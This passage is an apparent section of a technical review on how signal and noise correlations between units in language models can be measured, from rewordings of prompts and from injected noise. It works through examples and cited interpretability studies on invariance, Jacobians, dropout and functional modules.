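### What the covariance across wordings measures

The within-condition covariance of two units measures how far they share a sensitivity to wording. To derive this, let fᵢ(s, n) be the activation of unit i for a question with meaning s and a wording with nuisance features n, such as its formality and length. Let n̄ be the average of these features over the wordings. If the wordings stay close to the average, then

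fᵢ(s, n) ≈ fᵢ(s, n̄) + gᵢ · (n − n̄)

where gᵢ is the gradient, a list of how much the activation changes per unit of each nuisance feature. The first term is the same for every wording of a question, so it drops out of the covariance. With Σₙ for the covariance matrix of the nuisance features, this leaves

Cov(fᵢ, fⱼ | s) ≈ gᵢᵀ Σₙ gⱼ

If the features vary independently, the right-hand side is the sum, over features, of each feature's variance times the product of the two units' sensitivities to it. The covariance is positive when changes in wording mostly push the two units in the same direction. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong, 2026) gives the same relation for a whole layer of a language model.

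The formula has the same structure as B D Bᵀ in *Interpretation of correlated neural variability from models of feed-forward and recurrent circuits*, where independent noise spreads through a network's connections. In that model, the average noise correlation equals the average signal correlation if the neurons' external inputs are uncorrelated across stimuli. Something similar could happen in a transformer, where the same weights process both wording and meaning. Units with similar tuning to meaning might then also respond similarly to wording, even if they do not belong to a separate module.

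Two units can covary across wordings without either acting on the other. Neurons in the same layer of a transformer cannot influence each other at the same token position, but they receive the same input vector, so a change in wording that alters this vector can change both. Common input complicates the interpretation of noise correlations in brains in a similar way.

### Where the approximation fails

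The gradient describes only small changes around the average wording. Suppose two units respond to unusual formality in either direction, so that each has an activation of n², where n is the formality relative to the average. At n = 0 the gradient is zero, so the formula gives a covariance of zero. But if n has a standard normal distribution, the true covariance is 2 and the correlation is 1. Thresholds cause the same problem, since a neuron inactive for the average wording may become active for a few unusual ones.

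Wordings also change in steps, with nothing halfway between "buy" and "purchase", so the gradient has no direct meaning. A researcher can instead measure the difference between the activations the two wordings produce. If a feature has two equally common values, coded as −1 and 1, half this difference replaces the gradient. The formula is then exact for changes of any size, as long as the effects of different features add up. It fails if they interact, for example if a unit responds only to wordings that are both formal and long.

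The gradient can also depend on the condition. Yang and colleagues describe a model neuron that detects edges and gives opposite responses when black and white are swapped. If both versions are equally common, the neuron's average response is zero at every angle. Suppose two such neurons respond with (2, 1) or (−2, −1) to an edge at angle A, and with (2, −1) or (−2, 1) to an edge at angle B. Their covariance is 2 at angle A and −2 at angle B. The average responses are the same at both angles, but the product of the two responses distinguishes the angles on every trial.

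Yang and colleagues point out that a nuisance correlation can therefore carry a signal. Their recordings from monkey visual cortex were consistent with nearly optimal use of such patterns. Covariances of opposite sign cancel in an average, so anyone measuring correlations across wordings should also look at the covariance for each meaning separately.

### The choice of conditions

The most serious difficulty is that the noise correlation depends on which features of a prompt the analyst treats as condition and which as nuisance. Suppose that wordings vary independently in formality and length, each with a variance of 1. Unit 1 has a gradient of (2, 1), so its activation rises by 2 per unit of formality and by 1 per unit of length. Unit 2 has a gradient of (2, −1). Their covariance across wordings is 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3, and each has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, so the noise correlation is 3/5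 = 0.6.

Now suppose the analyst treats formal and informal questions as different conditions. Formality no longer varies within a condition, so each unit has a variance of 1, the covariance is −1 and the noise correlation is −1. If the analyst fixes length instead, the noise correlation is +1.

| What the condition fixes | Covariance | Variance of each unit | Noise correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
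| Meaning | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Meaning and formality | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Meaning and length | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Meaning, formality and length | 0 | 0 | undefined |

From row to row, the analyst has only moved parts of the same total covariance from within conditions to between them.

The noise correlation also depends on the choice of wordings. If the prompts varied less in formality, with a variance of 0.25 instead of 1, formality would contribute 1 to the covariance instead of 4. That would cancel the −1 from length, and the noise correlation in the first row would be zero. Two researchers could therefore study the same units under the same conditions and get different noise correlations because one of them wrote more varied prompts.

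Supporters can reply that brain experiments share the problem, since accounting for an animal's attention can also change a noise correlation. A researcher working with a transformer is in a better position, because the nuisance features are in the text and the same prompts can be regrouped in many ways. In the example, the researcher need only report that formality contributes 4 to the covariance and length contributes −1, because every row of the table can be calculated from these contributions and the corresponding variances.

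Stating the conditions and then varying them also lets researchers test claims about groups of units. If someone cites a noise correlation of 0.6 as evidence that two units work together, the correlation should at least keep its sign when the conditions or wordings change. The pair in the example would fail this test.

This reply is convincing for features that the researcher can label, such as formality and length. But someone who believes that a transformer has only signal would point out that, once labelled, these features' contributions look like ordinary signal covariances, so the disagreement is mostly about names. The within-condition covariance is more useful for the many features that nobody has labelled, such as rhythm, emphasis or the rarity of a word, because it combines their effects without requiring a list of them.

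*Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that paraphrases are often similar in meaning but not identical, and that they carry different amounts of information. Some of the covariance across paraphrases may therefore come from differences in meaning.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measured how much paraphrasing affects models' answers. A language model wrote four paraphrases of each of 30 open-ended prompts, and 42 models answered each version 20 times. The average similarity was 0.821 between answers to the same wording and 0.781 between answers to different wordings. Changing the wording thus made only slightly more difference than repeating the prompt, which suggests that the paraphrases mostly preserved the meaning. The study compared only answers, and activations may differ much more.

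### How rewording moves a model's activations

Two studies from the University of Nebraska Omaha compared how rewording a sentence and changing its meaning affect language models internally. Dasgupta and colleagues built 1,400 groups of sentences on 13 broad subjects. Each group contained an original sentence, 20 rewordings and 20 sentences with a different meaning, half of them on the same topic as the original. One original was "What is the official language of France?" Its rewordings included "Which language holds official status in France?", and its sentences with a different meaning included a question about the national currency. They ran all 57,400 sentences through nine models with 4 to 16 billion weights and recorded the vector at the last token.

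For each group, they looked for directions in which changes of meaning moved the vector a lot and rewordings moved it little. They used half the variants to find these directions and kept the other half for testing. In the three groups for which they report results, about 98–99% of the squared difference between two groups' average vectors lay along these directions.

This figure shows that differences in meaning lie mostly within the chosen directions, but not how much the rewordings vary outside them. In a second, more direct test, Dasgupta and colleagues replaced the part of a sentence's vector that lay along the chosen directions with the corresponding part from another sentence. They measured the resulting change in next-token probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. The divergence was 0.03–0.05 when the other sentence was a rewording, 0.34–0.43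 when it came from the same group but had a different meaning, and 0.97–0.99 when it came from another group.

These results suggest that rewording causes little variation along the directions that matter most for meaning. In terms of population coding, much of the noise is then nearly perpendicular to the signal, so a linear readout loses little information. But the separation was incomplete. Swapping the rest of the vector instead changed the predictions noticeably, even between rewordings, so that part probably contains both wording and meaning.

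Dasgupta and colleagues calculated a covariance matrix across the rewordings of each sentence, but these matrices can't be used as tables of noise correlations, for two reasons. First, they measured deviations from the original sentence instead of from the average over its rewordings. Suppose two units vary independently across rewordings, each with a variance of 1, and the original sentence lies 1 below the average for both. The average squared deviation from the original is then 1 + 1 = 2 for each unit, and the average product is 0 + 1 = 1, which gives an apparent correlation of 0.5 between unrelated units. Second, each matrix came from only ten rewordings, far too few to estimate the correlations among thousands of units. Subtracting the average for each group of rewordings and pooling the residuals from all 28,000 would solve both problems.

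In the second study, *Invariant Atoms*, Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) looked for directions that work for all sentences at once. They used seven models from different families and 64,093 sentences in 1,400 groups. The sentences included eight kinds of rewording, such as formal, casual, passive and verbose versions, and seven kinds of change in meaning, such as negations and changes of quantity. For a set of directions, they computed the ratio of the squared movement caused by a change in meaning to the average squared movement caused by rewording the same sentence. This ratio compares variation between conditions with variation within them, but does not give a covariance between units.

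With random directions, the ratio was between 0.57 and 0.86 in all seven models. Random directions sample the whole vector evenly, so a ratio below 1 means that rewording a sentence typically moved the vector further than changing its meaning. The variation across wordings is therefore large, unlike the variation from rounding. This may be partly because the changes in meaning were small, while turning a statement into a question or a command can change its final token.

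Ahtesham and Zhong then trained a set of 256 directions to capture changes in meaning and ignore rewording, and the ratio rose to between 1.05 and 2.05. When they trained the directions only to reconstruct changes in meaning, without a penalty for responding to rewordings, the ratio was between 0.58 and 1.02. The variation across wordings provided information that the changes in meaning alone did not.

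The directions also worked for new kinds of rewording. When two of the eight kinds were left out of training at a time, the ratio for the missing kinds stayed above 1 in every model (1.13 to 3.32). It was lowest for simplified and verbose versions. For groups of sentences not used in training, the ratio ranged from 0.96 to 1.76, with one model below 1. Wording therefore seems to have partly consistent effects across sentences, which a useful noise correlation would require. The consistency has limits, since training runs with different random seeds recovered similar but not identical directions.

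The directions also had some influence on the models' output. Ahtesham and Zhong took sentences whose meaning had been changed and removed from the vector the 32 strongest contributions to the change. This typically reduced the divergence from the predictions for the original sentence by 7–29%, depending on the model. Removing equally large contributions along other learned directions had almost no effect.

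### Averaging over wordings

If wordings behave like trials, averaging over them should reduce noise. In *Modeling the Language Cortex with Form-Independent and Enriched Representations of Sentence Meaning*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) found that averaging over wordings improved predictions of human brain activity from language models.

In Saha and colleagues' main dataset, five people had read 627 sentences in a scanner. The researchers had a language model write 70 paraphrases of each sentence, passed them through several other models and averaged the resulting vectors. They then used a regression to predict the brain's response to the original sentence from this average. With five or fewer paraphrases, the predictions were worse than those from the original sentence's vector. They improved steadily with more paraphrases and were sometimes better than the original's, mainly with the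 stronger models. The benefit was weaker in a second dataset of 1,000 six-word sentences.

The steady improvement resembles the effect of trial averaging, but noise reduction may not be the only cause. Each paraphrase can add a little information, and paraphrases with extra plausible details predicted the brain's response to the longer passages even better. Averaging usually narrowed the gap to the original sentence without closing it. Saha and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap reflects a response to the exact wording that people read. If they are right, wording is partly signal for the brain too, and averaging removes some signal that a researcher might want to keep.

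Averaging can also help find the parts of a model that perform a task. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied two small language models on 12 tasks, using 100 examples per task and five wordings of each example. They measured gradients of the model's error with respect to its weights, not with respect to wording as in the formula above. They averaged each example's gradients over its five wordings, looked for patterns that the examples shared, and ranked the attention heads by their part in those patterns.

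One task was to identify who receives something in a sentence with two names. Earlier researchers had found 26 heads that GPT-2 Small uses for this, and the ten heads that Zhang and colleagues ranked highest were all among them. Methods that compare matched pairs of prompts did better over the whole ranking. The overlap in the top ten supports treating what different wordings have in common as signal. It doesn't show whether the differences between wordings are informative, because Zhang and colleagues averaged over those differences and did not measure covariance between activations.

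### The closest measurement of correlations between units

In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring a noise correlation. They studied models that match images with captions by turning each into a vector, of which CLIP is the best known. They put the class names of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, into the caption "a photo of a …" and then into about 400 other templates. For each new template, they recorded how the caption's vector changed for every class name and subtracted the average change over all names. They then computed the covariance between the vector's coordinates in what remained. The ratio of the off-diagonal entries' magnitude to that of the whole matrix was close to 1, and they concluded that the noise was extremely correlated.

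But a ratio near 1 does not require strong correlations between pairs, because the matrix has so many pairs. If a vector had 512 numbers with equal variances, as a typical CLIP model might produce, and every pair had a correlation of 0.2 or −0.2, the ratio would be √(511 × 0.04 / (1 + 511 × 0.04)) = 0.98. With independent numbers, chance correlations across ImageNet's 1,000 classes would still give a ratio of about 0.58. The measured values are well above this baseline, so the correlations are real, but most of them could be modest.

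The covariance that Chowers and colleagues measured also differs from the usual noise covariance. They compared class names under the same change of template and subtracted each template's average effect, which left only the part of the effect that varies between class names. A template that raised two numbers in the model's final output by the same amount for every class name would contribute nothing to their covariance, although it would contribute to the covariance across wordings. These output numbers were the units, and the article summarises them in one figure per template without listing individual pairs.

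Existing work shows that rewording a prompt causes large and partly consistent variation in activations, but none of these studies measured noise correlations between pairs of neurons, attention heads or learned features in a language model. A brief search of the literature found no other study that did.

### A measurement protocol

A researcher could measure them with a crossed design, in which every question appears in every wording. For example, the questions might ask for the capitals of 200 countries, and each might appear in the same 100 sentence templates. Every activation then splits into four parts:

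activation = overall average + question effect + wording effect + interaction

The question effect is a question's average over wordings minus the overall average, and the wording effect is a template's average over questions minus the overall average. The interaction is what remains. The signal correlation is the correlation between two units' question effects. The within-condition covariance is the covariance of their wording effects plus that of their interactions, and these two terms are worth reporting separately. Two units may have correlated wording effects because both respond to a polite opening, regardless of the question. A correlation between their interactions means that wording affects both units more for some questions than for others, which is closer to what Chowers and colleagues measured.

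Crossing questions with templates also reduces how much noise leaks into the signal correlation. When every question uses the same templates, the effects of wording shift every question's average by the same amount and cancel, so only interactions between question and template still leak in.

The activations should come from the same token at the same position. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) mentions that a model's internal vectors may contain small variations due to token position. If one wording ends in "France?" and another in "please.", the variation due to the different last tokens could easily be larger. The researcher can avoid both by giving all prompts the same number of tokens and the same closing phrase, and recording at the end of that phrase. If matching the length would make the wording unnatural, the researcher can let length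 vary and report its contribution separately.

The number of templates limits the precision of the estimated correlation more than the number of prompts does. Suppose a researcher uses 1,000 questions and ten templates, and each template has the same effect on every question. The 10,000 prompts then contain only ten different wording effects. Two unrelated units would typically have a correlation of about 0.33 in magnitude by chance, since the standard deviation of a correlation between independent quantities is 1/√(10 − 1) with ten templates. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 takes about 100 templates. In brain experiments, by contrast, the noise on different trials is usually close to independent, so every additional trial makes the estimate more precise.

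The shuffle control must also change. If the researcher reordered the ten templates separately for each question, as neuroscientists reorder trials within each condition, chance correlations would be only about 0.01, because the 1,000 random orders average out. Almost any pair of units would then seem to have a significant noise correlation. The researcher should instead choose one random order of the templates for unit 2, apply it to all questions, and repeat this many times. The shuffled data then keep each unit's ten wording effects, and only the pairing between the units changes.

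Finally, the researcher should estimate the correlations from some kinds of wording and test them on others. Holding out whole kinds, as Ahtesham and Zhong did, is a harder test than holding out random templates, because formal templates resemble one another. Yu and colleagues ran a similar test in mice, asking whether noise correlations during gratings predicted those during films. The analysis should also include several definitions of the condition, such as meaning alone, meaning plus formality and meaning plus length. If the correlations between units in a language model predicted those for new kinds of wording better than signal correlations alone did, they would describe a lasting relation between the units. They would mainly describe the prompts if they changed sign as easily as in the example with formality and length.

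## The view that noise should be added on purpose

Researchers can also create trials in a transformer by running the same prompt repeatedly, each time adding new random numbers to the activations at one layer and recording a later layer. Each forward pass is then a trial, and the exact prompt is the condition. Supporters of this approach point out that the researcher knows the distribution of the noise and never has to decide which prompts mean the same thing.

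### What injected noise measures

The Jacobian J is a table with a row for each unit in the later layer and a column for each unit in the earlier one. Each entry is the amount by which the later unit changes per unit of change in the earlier one. If the noise is weak, the gradient formula for wordings also applies here, with random changes to activations in place of nuisance features. For all the later units at once, and with Σ for the covariance matrix of the noise, it becomes

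noise covariance ≈ J Σ Jᵀ

*Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation* (2019) uses this formula to calculate how noise passes through a network, one layer at a time. The formula is exact for a layer that only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, and approximate for a nonlinear layer.

The simplest choice is independent noise with the same variance σ² at every earlier unit, which turns the formula into σ² J Jᵀ. Write gᵢ for row i of J, which lists the sensitivities of later unit i to all the earlier units. Two later units then have a covariance of σ² gᵢ · gⱼ and standard deviations of σ|gᵢ| and σ|gⱼ|, so

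noise correlation ≈ gᵢ · gⱼ / (|gᵢ| |gⱼ|)

When the noise is weak, the noise correlation between two units is approximately the cosine of the angle between their lists of sensitivities. If two units have sensitivities of (2, 1) and (1, 2) to a pair of earlier units, their noise correlation is 4/5 = 0.8. The noise strength σ cancels out, so if halving σ changes the correlation, the noise is too strong for the approximation.

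### What it adds to weights and ablations

A transformer's weights describe the direct connections between its parts, but one unit can affect another several layers later along many paths, and the size of the effect depends on the prompt. If an early unit raises a later one by 1 along one path and lowers it by 1 along another, both paths appear in the weights, but the total effect, which the Jacobian measures, is zero. An ablation also measures a total effect, but only for the unit removed, and removing a unit whose activation is already zero changes nothing. Noise disturbs all the earlier units at once, including those with zero activation, so a single set of passes shows how far any two later units depend on the same earlier units, though it does not show that either later unit acts on the other.

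Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, can find J without added noise. It gives the exact sensitivities of one later unit in one backward pass, so it is clearly the better method for a few units. For 10,000 units it takes 10,000 backward passes, whereas 1,000 noisy forward passes estimate the correlation of every pair with a standard error of at most about 0.03.

Finding out which earlier units are responsible takes more passes. In *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*, Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026) correlated injected noise with the resulting change in a network's output to estimate the gradient. They calculated that with n earlier units and k passes, the expected squared cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about k/(k + n + 1). With 4,000 units, 1,000 passes would give only 0.2. The precision of a correlation between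 two later units does not depend on n.

Similar covariances can recover individual weights. *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (Ikemoto, 2026) studied small networks whose units fire only when noise is present. Ikemoto estimated the weight from one unit to another in the next layer by dividing the covariance of the first unit's output and the second unit's input by the variance of the first unit's output. Networks trained with these estimates recognised handwritten digits with accuracy within two percentage points of networks trained with ordinary backpropagation.

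This calculation requires the noise to be independent across units. Suppose a later unit has a weight of 0 from unit A and 1 from unit B. If A and B have equal variances and a noise correlation of 0.5, the estimated weight from A is 0.5. Common input causes the same error in brain recordings. When researchers add noise to a network, they can make it independent at the layer where it enters, but it does not stay independent in later layers.

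Kang and colleagues and Ikemoto both used within-condition covariances between an earlier quantity and a later one, and neither studied transformers. A researcher correlating two units in the same layer also needs a baseline. If the two units' sensitivities to 4,000 earlier units pointed in random directions, a typical correlation would be about 0.016 in magnitude, rising to 0.1 if those directions were confined to a space of 100 dimensions. Kang and colleagues found that training concentrates the sensitivities of image-recognition networks in relatively few directions, so a correlation of 0.1 may be unremarkable. It is safer to compare it with the correlations of other pairs in the same layer than with zero.

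### Noise outside the usual range

Real inputs produce activations in only a small part of the space of possible activations. If these activations vary mainly along 100 of 4,000 directions, independent noise of equal variance puts only 2.5% of its variance along those directions. Kang and colleagues argue that a network's response to the rest of the noise is "essentially undefined", because training never shaped that response and it depends largely on the random initial weights.

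Large disturbances can also activate parts of a network that normal inputs leave inactive. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls these parts hidden pathways. A noise correlation that came from such a pathway would be a real property of the network, but it would not reflect how the network normally works.

Strong noise also breaks the linear approximation. Suppose one unit equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise, and another equals −z when z is negative and zero otherwise. If z is 1 and the noise is weak, the second unit stays at zero and doesn't correlate with the first. As the noise becomes much stronger, the correlation between them approaches −0.47. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) handles stronger noise by treating the input to each nonlinearity as normally distributed and calculating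 the mean and covariance of the output. Even when this calculation is correct, it describes the network's response to strong noise, which can differ from its response to weak noise.

Weak noise has a different problem in language models, which tend to suppress small disturbances. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated the vector at an early layer by increasing angles and measured the change near the end of the model, which stayed small up to a certain angle and then grew. They compared directions that represent a concept, such as wealth or gender, with mixtures of two such directions. If the response depended only on a squared sum of the form a Jacobian gives, the concept directions would have no special status.

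For random directions, the measurements fitted a squared sum. For concept directions in six models, the best exponent was about 2.3 instead of 2. If a model is equally sensitive to two concepts, an exponent of 2.3 means that an even mixture of them has to be about 5% larger than either one alone to have the same effect. This departure from the Jacobian formula is modest, but it affects the directions that matter most to someone looking for meaningful features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the size of the response, not the covariance of units, so the effect on noise correlations is unknown.

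One remedy is to shape the noise like the network's natural variation. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) gives a recipe: record how a layer's activations change when the inputs change, compute the covariance matrix of these changes, and add noise with the same covariance. Kang and colleagues instead confine the noise to the main directions of activity. Shaping keeps more of the noise within the usual range, but it also changes the answer. Take two later units with sensitivities of (2, 1) and (2, −1) to two earlier units, and assume that their responses are linear:

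| Noise added to the earlier units | Variances | Noise correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal variance | 1 and 1 | 0.6 |
| Matched to usual activity, in which the first unit varies more | 4 and 1 | 0.88 |
| Dropout of half the units, with current activations of 1 and 2 | 1 and 4 | 0 |

Giving every neuron noise of equal variance is also an arbitrary choice, because the effect depends on how the neurons are scaled. In many networks, a researcher can multiply a neuron's activation by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten without changing what the network computes. Noise of the same size in that neuron then has a tenth of its former effect downstream, which changes the noise correlations there. Scaling the noise to each neuron's usual activity avoids this problem, but what counts as usual depends on the set of prompts. If the researcher instead models the noise on the variation between rewordings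 of a prompt, they must again decide which prompts count as equivalent.

Injected noise has a known distribution, as supporters of the method say, but the researcher still has to choose that distribution and the layer where the noise enters. A noise correlation that holds across several noise strengths, distribution shapes and injection layers is better evidence of a lasting relation between units than one found in a single setting.

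### Comparing networks by their noise

Researchers have used added noise mainly to compare whole networks. Duong, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Representational Dissimilarity Metric Spaces for Stochastic Neural Networks*, introduced distances that take into account the noise covariance as well as the mean response. For a single unit with normally distributed responses, their main distance between two networks under one condition is

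distance² = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

where m is the unit's mean and s its standard deviation in each network. For many units, the second term compares the whole covariance matrices. Suppose two networks give the same mean responses, and each has two units with a noise variance of 1. If the noise correlation is 0.8 in one network and zero in the other, a comparison of means gives a distance of zero, while this one gives 0.65.

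Duong and colleagues tried the method on 339 image-recognition networks trained on pictures with different amounts of noise added to patches. They then added noise to test pictures and recorded the activity of a layer near the output, which gave a within-condition covariance for each picture. They compared all 57,291 pairs of networks, and using only the covariances gave a different arrangement of the networks than using only the means. The covariances therefore contained information about how the networks differed that the means did not.

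They found something similar in recordings from the visual cortex of 31 mice. The mice differed about as much in their mean responses as in their noise covariances, but the two kinds of difference were only weakly correlated. The mice differed more in their covariances when viewing gratings and more in their means when viewing natural scenes.

These distances do not show which units work together. Neuron 1 in one network has no particular counterpart in another, so the method first rotates one network's activity to match the other's as closely as possible. Rotation mixes the units, so a noise correlation of 0.8 between two of them can become −0.8 after a quarter turn.

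Correlated noise also complicates comparisons of mean responses. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, studied a measure that asks whether two networks treat the same pairs of stimuli as similar. They proved that the variance of their estimate of the squared distance D² is at most a constant times

D²e + e², where e = 1/M + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂

Here M is the number of stimuli, and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of units sampled from the two networks. With 100 units from each network, increasing the number of stimuli from 100 to 10,000 reduces e only from 0.03 to about 0.02. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend sampling roughly as many units as stimuli.

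One trial per stimulus is enough for an unbiased estimate if the noise is independent between units, but two are necessary and sufficient if it is correlated. The calculation multiplies the responses of different units to the same stimulus, so when both responses come from one trial, their shared noise is counted as signal. Taking them from different trials removes the error, as in the split-half method for signal correlations. This result matters most for brains, because in a transformer with weak injected noise, the researcher can run the prompt without noise instead. This works because, to first order, the mean output equals the output for the mean input, as *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) derives.

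### Noise stability

In *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) examine how stable a transformer's output is when there is noise in all its inputs at once. They define noise stability as the average of f(X) · f(Y), where f is one output and X and Y are random inputs with a correlation of ρ between matching entries.

This is closely related to the split between signal and noise, though it compares one output with itself rather than with another unit's output. X and Y are like two trials that share part of their input and each have independent noise. If the shared part is the condition, the covariance of f(X) and f(Y) is the output's signal variance. Replacing f(Y) with a second unit's response to Y would give the two units' signal covariance.

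Haris and colleagues derive a formula for the stability of a unit that passes on positive inputs and sets negative ones to zero. When half of the input's variance is shared (ρ = 0.5), the formula gives 0.304. Subtracting the squared mean of 0.159 leaves a signal variance of 0.145, so the shared half of the input's variance accounts for only about 43% of the output's total variance of 0.341.

Attention can lose stability more abruptly. Haris and colleagues show that in very wide attention layers with random weights, each position takes its information from a single other position. Noise can change which position that is, and the new output is then unrelated to the previous one. A Jacobian would not predict this switch because it describes only small changes around one pattern of attention.

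### Whether the probe is neutral

Adding noise may itself change what a language model computes, because models can sometimes detect it. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion weights. They gave each model two sentences, disturbed its activations on one of them with either Gaussian noise or dropout, and asked which sentence was affected. Once the disturbance was strong enough, every model answered correctly at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%.

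Fornasiere and colleagues tested whether the noise drew the models towards the disturbed sentence whatever the question. They asked easy questions about the content of the sentences, such as which one was about animals. Over a range of noise strengths, the models answered at least 95% of these correctly while locating the noise better than chance. When the models saw a single undisturbed sentence, none reported a disturbance more than 12.6% of the time. At the top of the range, most models reported added noise at least 95.9% of the time and dropout at least 66% of the time.

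Some later units must therefore respond to the presence of noise, which could create noise correlations unrelated to the prompt. Two units whose activations both increase with the size of the disturbance, whatever its direction, would be correlated across noisy passes even if their first-order sensitivities were zero.

But Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, got a different result with a smaller disturbance. They changed the vector at one of ten token positions in a single layer and asked three models which position had changed. When the change represented a concept, the models were right 44–66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. They did worse than guessing when the change was the same size but in a random direction.

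The difference may come from how much of the model the researchers disturbed. Fornasiere and colleagues usually added noise at every layer and to every token of a sentence, although disturbing only the first third of the layers worked slightly better. Estimating a Jacobian requires noise at only one layer and position, and a model may not report noise that limited. The noise could still have side effects, because a model's answer reflects only part of its activity. The safest approach is to keep the noise well below the strength at which a model can locate it, and to check that weakening it further does not change the correlations.

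### Signal and noise correlations in 4-bit arithmetic

*Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit* (2026) calculates signal and noise correlations in transformers, under those names. The noise comes from deliberately rounding each number to four binary digits to save computing time. This is far coarser than the rounding that makes ordinary forward passes differ slightly. The study compares a standard GPT with nGPT, a version that keeps its weight and activation vectors at a fixed length.

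A layer computes each output as a dot product, a sum of 4,096 products of a weight and an activation. The exact value of each product is the signal, and the error from rounding is the noise. For either one, the average correlation between the terms of the sum is

average correlation = (variance of the sum / sum of the variances − 1) / 4,095

The signal correlation was 1.32 × 10⁻³ in nGPT and 9.31 × 10⁻⁵ in GPT. The noise correlation was around 10⁻⁶ in both.

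These tiny correlations matter because the sum has so many terms. They multiply the variance of the summed signal by 1 + 4,095 × 0.00132 = 6.4 in nGPT, but only by 1.4 in GPT, and correlation leaves the summed noise almost unchanged. The signal-to-noise ratio should therefore be about 4.6 times as high in nGPT, close to the measured difference of about fivefold. For the same mathematical reason, positive noise correlations limit what a brain gains by averaging neurons, but here the positive correlation is in the signal, so it raises the signal-to-noise ratio.

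These correlations differ from signal and noise correlations in neuroscience because they relate the terms within a single dot product, not the activations of two neurons. The variances are also taken across different inputs, without grouping them into conditions or repeating any of them. Both are therefore total correlations, one between the exact terms and the other between their rounding errors. The near-zero noise correlation shows that rounding errors in different terms are almost independent, but it provides no evidence about whether neurons in a transformer share noise.

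### Dropout and retrained copies

Adding noise during training can also affect what a network learns. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012 to stop units from depending too closely on one another. On each training step, dropout sets each unit's activation to zero with probability p and divides the remaining activations by 1 − p, which keeps each unit's expected activation the same.

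Training that penalises errors caused by dropout noise favours redundant codes, in which several units carry the same information. Suppose a later unit needs an input of size v. If one earlier unit supplies it all, dropout with probability p gives the input a variance of v²p/(1 − p). If ten units each supply a tenth, the variance is ten times smaller. With p = 0.1, the standard deviation falls from 33% of v to about 11%.

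Dropout's pressure toward redundancy may be weak or absent in current language models. Fornasiere and colleagues note that many recent models omit dropout, although some large ones still use it. Other kinds of noise in training can also affect learning. Haris and colleagues rewarded a small transformer for giving similar outputs after random changes to its input. It learned a form of modular arithmetic in about 3,300 training steps instead of 4,500, but they did not measure its redundancy.

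Another way to get repeats is to train the same model several times from different random starting weights and give each copy the same prompt. The variation then comes from chance differences in training. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 trained this way, using total correlations between neurons in different copies over 100 million tokens. Only 1–5% of neurons had a close counterpart in the other copies.

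This makes noise correlations across copies hard to define, because most pairs of neurons in one copy have no matching pair in the next. Analyzing only the matching neurons would select those whose responses vary least from copy to copy. Five copies are also too few, since two unrelated neurons would typically have a correlation of about 0.5 in magnitude by chance. Even with hundreds of copies, the correlations would measure how random differences in training affect two neurons together, which may differ from how the neurons work together within one trained model.

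## Whether correlated activity identifies functional modules in language models

A functional module is a group of units that together carry out an identifiable part of a computation, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Correlated activity can suggest which units form a module, since units that work together should be active on the same inputs, but it isn't enough to identify one because units doing unrelated jobs can also be active on the same inputs. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to change the units and see what happens to the model's output.

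In an informal 2022 experiment, researchers could not tell whether different parts of two of Meta's OPT models handled different kinds of text. They gave the models ten texts and compared the resulting vectors. The vectors for machine-learning papers resembled one another, as did those for code, but those for news articles did not. Later work has grouped the units themselves.

### Networks extracted with brain-imaging methods

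Researchers who study brain scans often use independent component analysis to extract networks. This method describes a recording as a sum of patterns, each with its own time course, and chooses time courses that are as statistically independent as possible. The units with the largest weights in a pattern form a network. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, applied the method to GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B, treating successive tokens as successive moments. Their units were the numbers that each layer's neurons jointly add to a token's vector. GPT-2 has 9,216 of these across its layers.

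Liu, Gao and colleagues pooled 100 texts from each of four collections (news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code) and extracted ten template networks from each model. Their method uses the total covariance across all tokens, without subtracting an average for each text or topic. They then extracted networks from further individual texts and compared them with the templates, counting a match when two networks shared more than 20% of their combined units. Their counts add up to 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen and 19 in ChatGLM. They suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten networks are too few. That may be right, but 19 matches are little evidence of recurring networks in ChatGLM, the largest model.

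Masking a network, which means setting its units to zero, tests whether the model depends on it. A GPT-2 trained to sort news stories by topic was normally 86% accurate. Masking one network of 36 units reduced this to 57%, and masking another of 21 units reduced it to 66%, while masking most of the others made little difference. Masking a random 15% of all units left the accuracy at 85%. Masking all ten networks in Qwen reduced its accuracy to zero on several tasks, including some with only two possible answers, where guessing would give about 50%. The model must have stopped producing usable answers, so the masking damaged something more general than the skill each task was meant to test.

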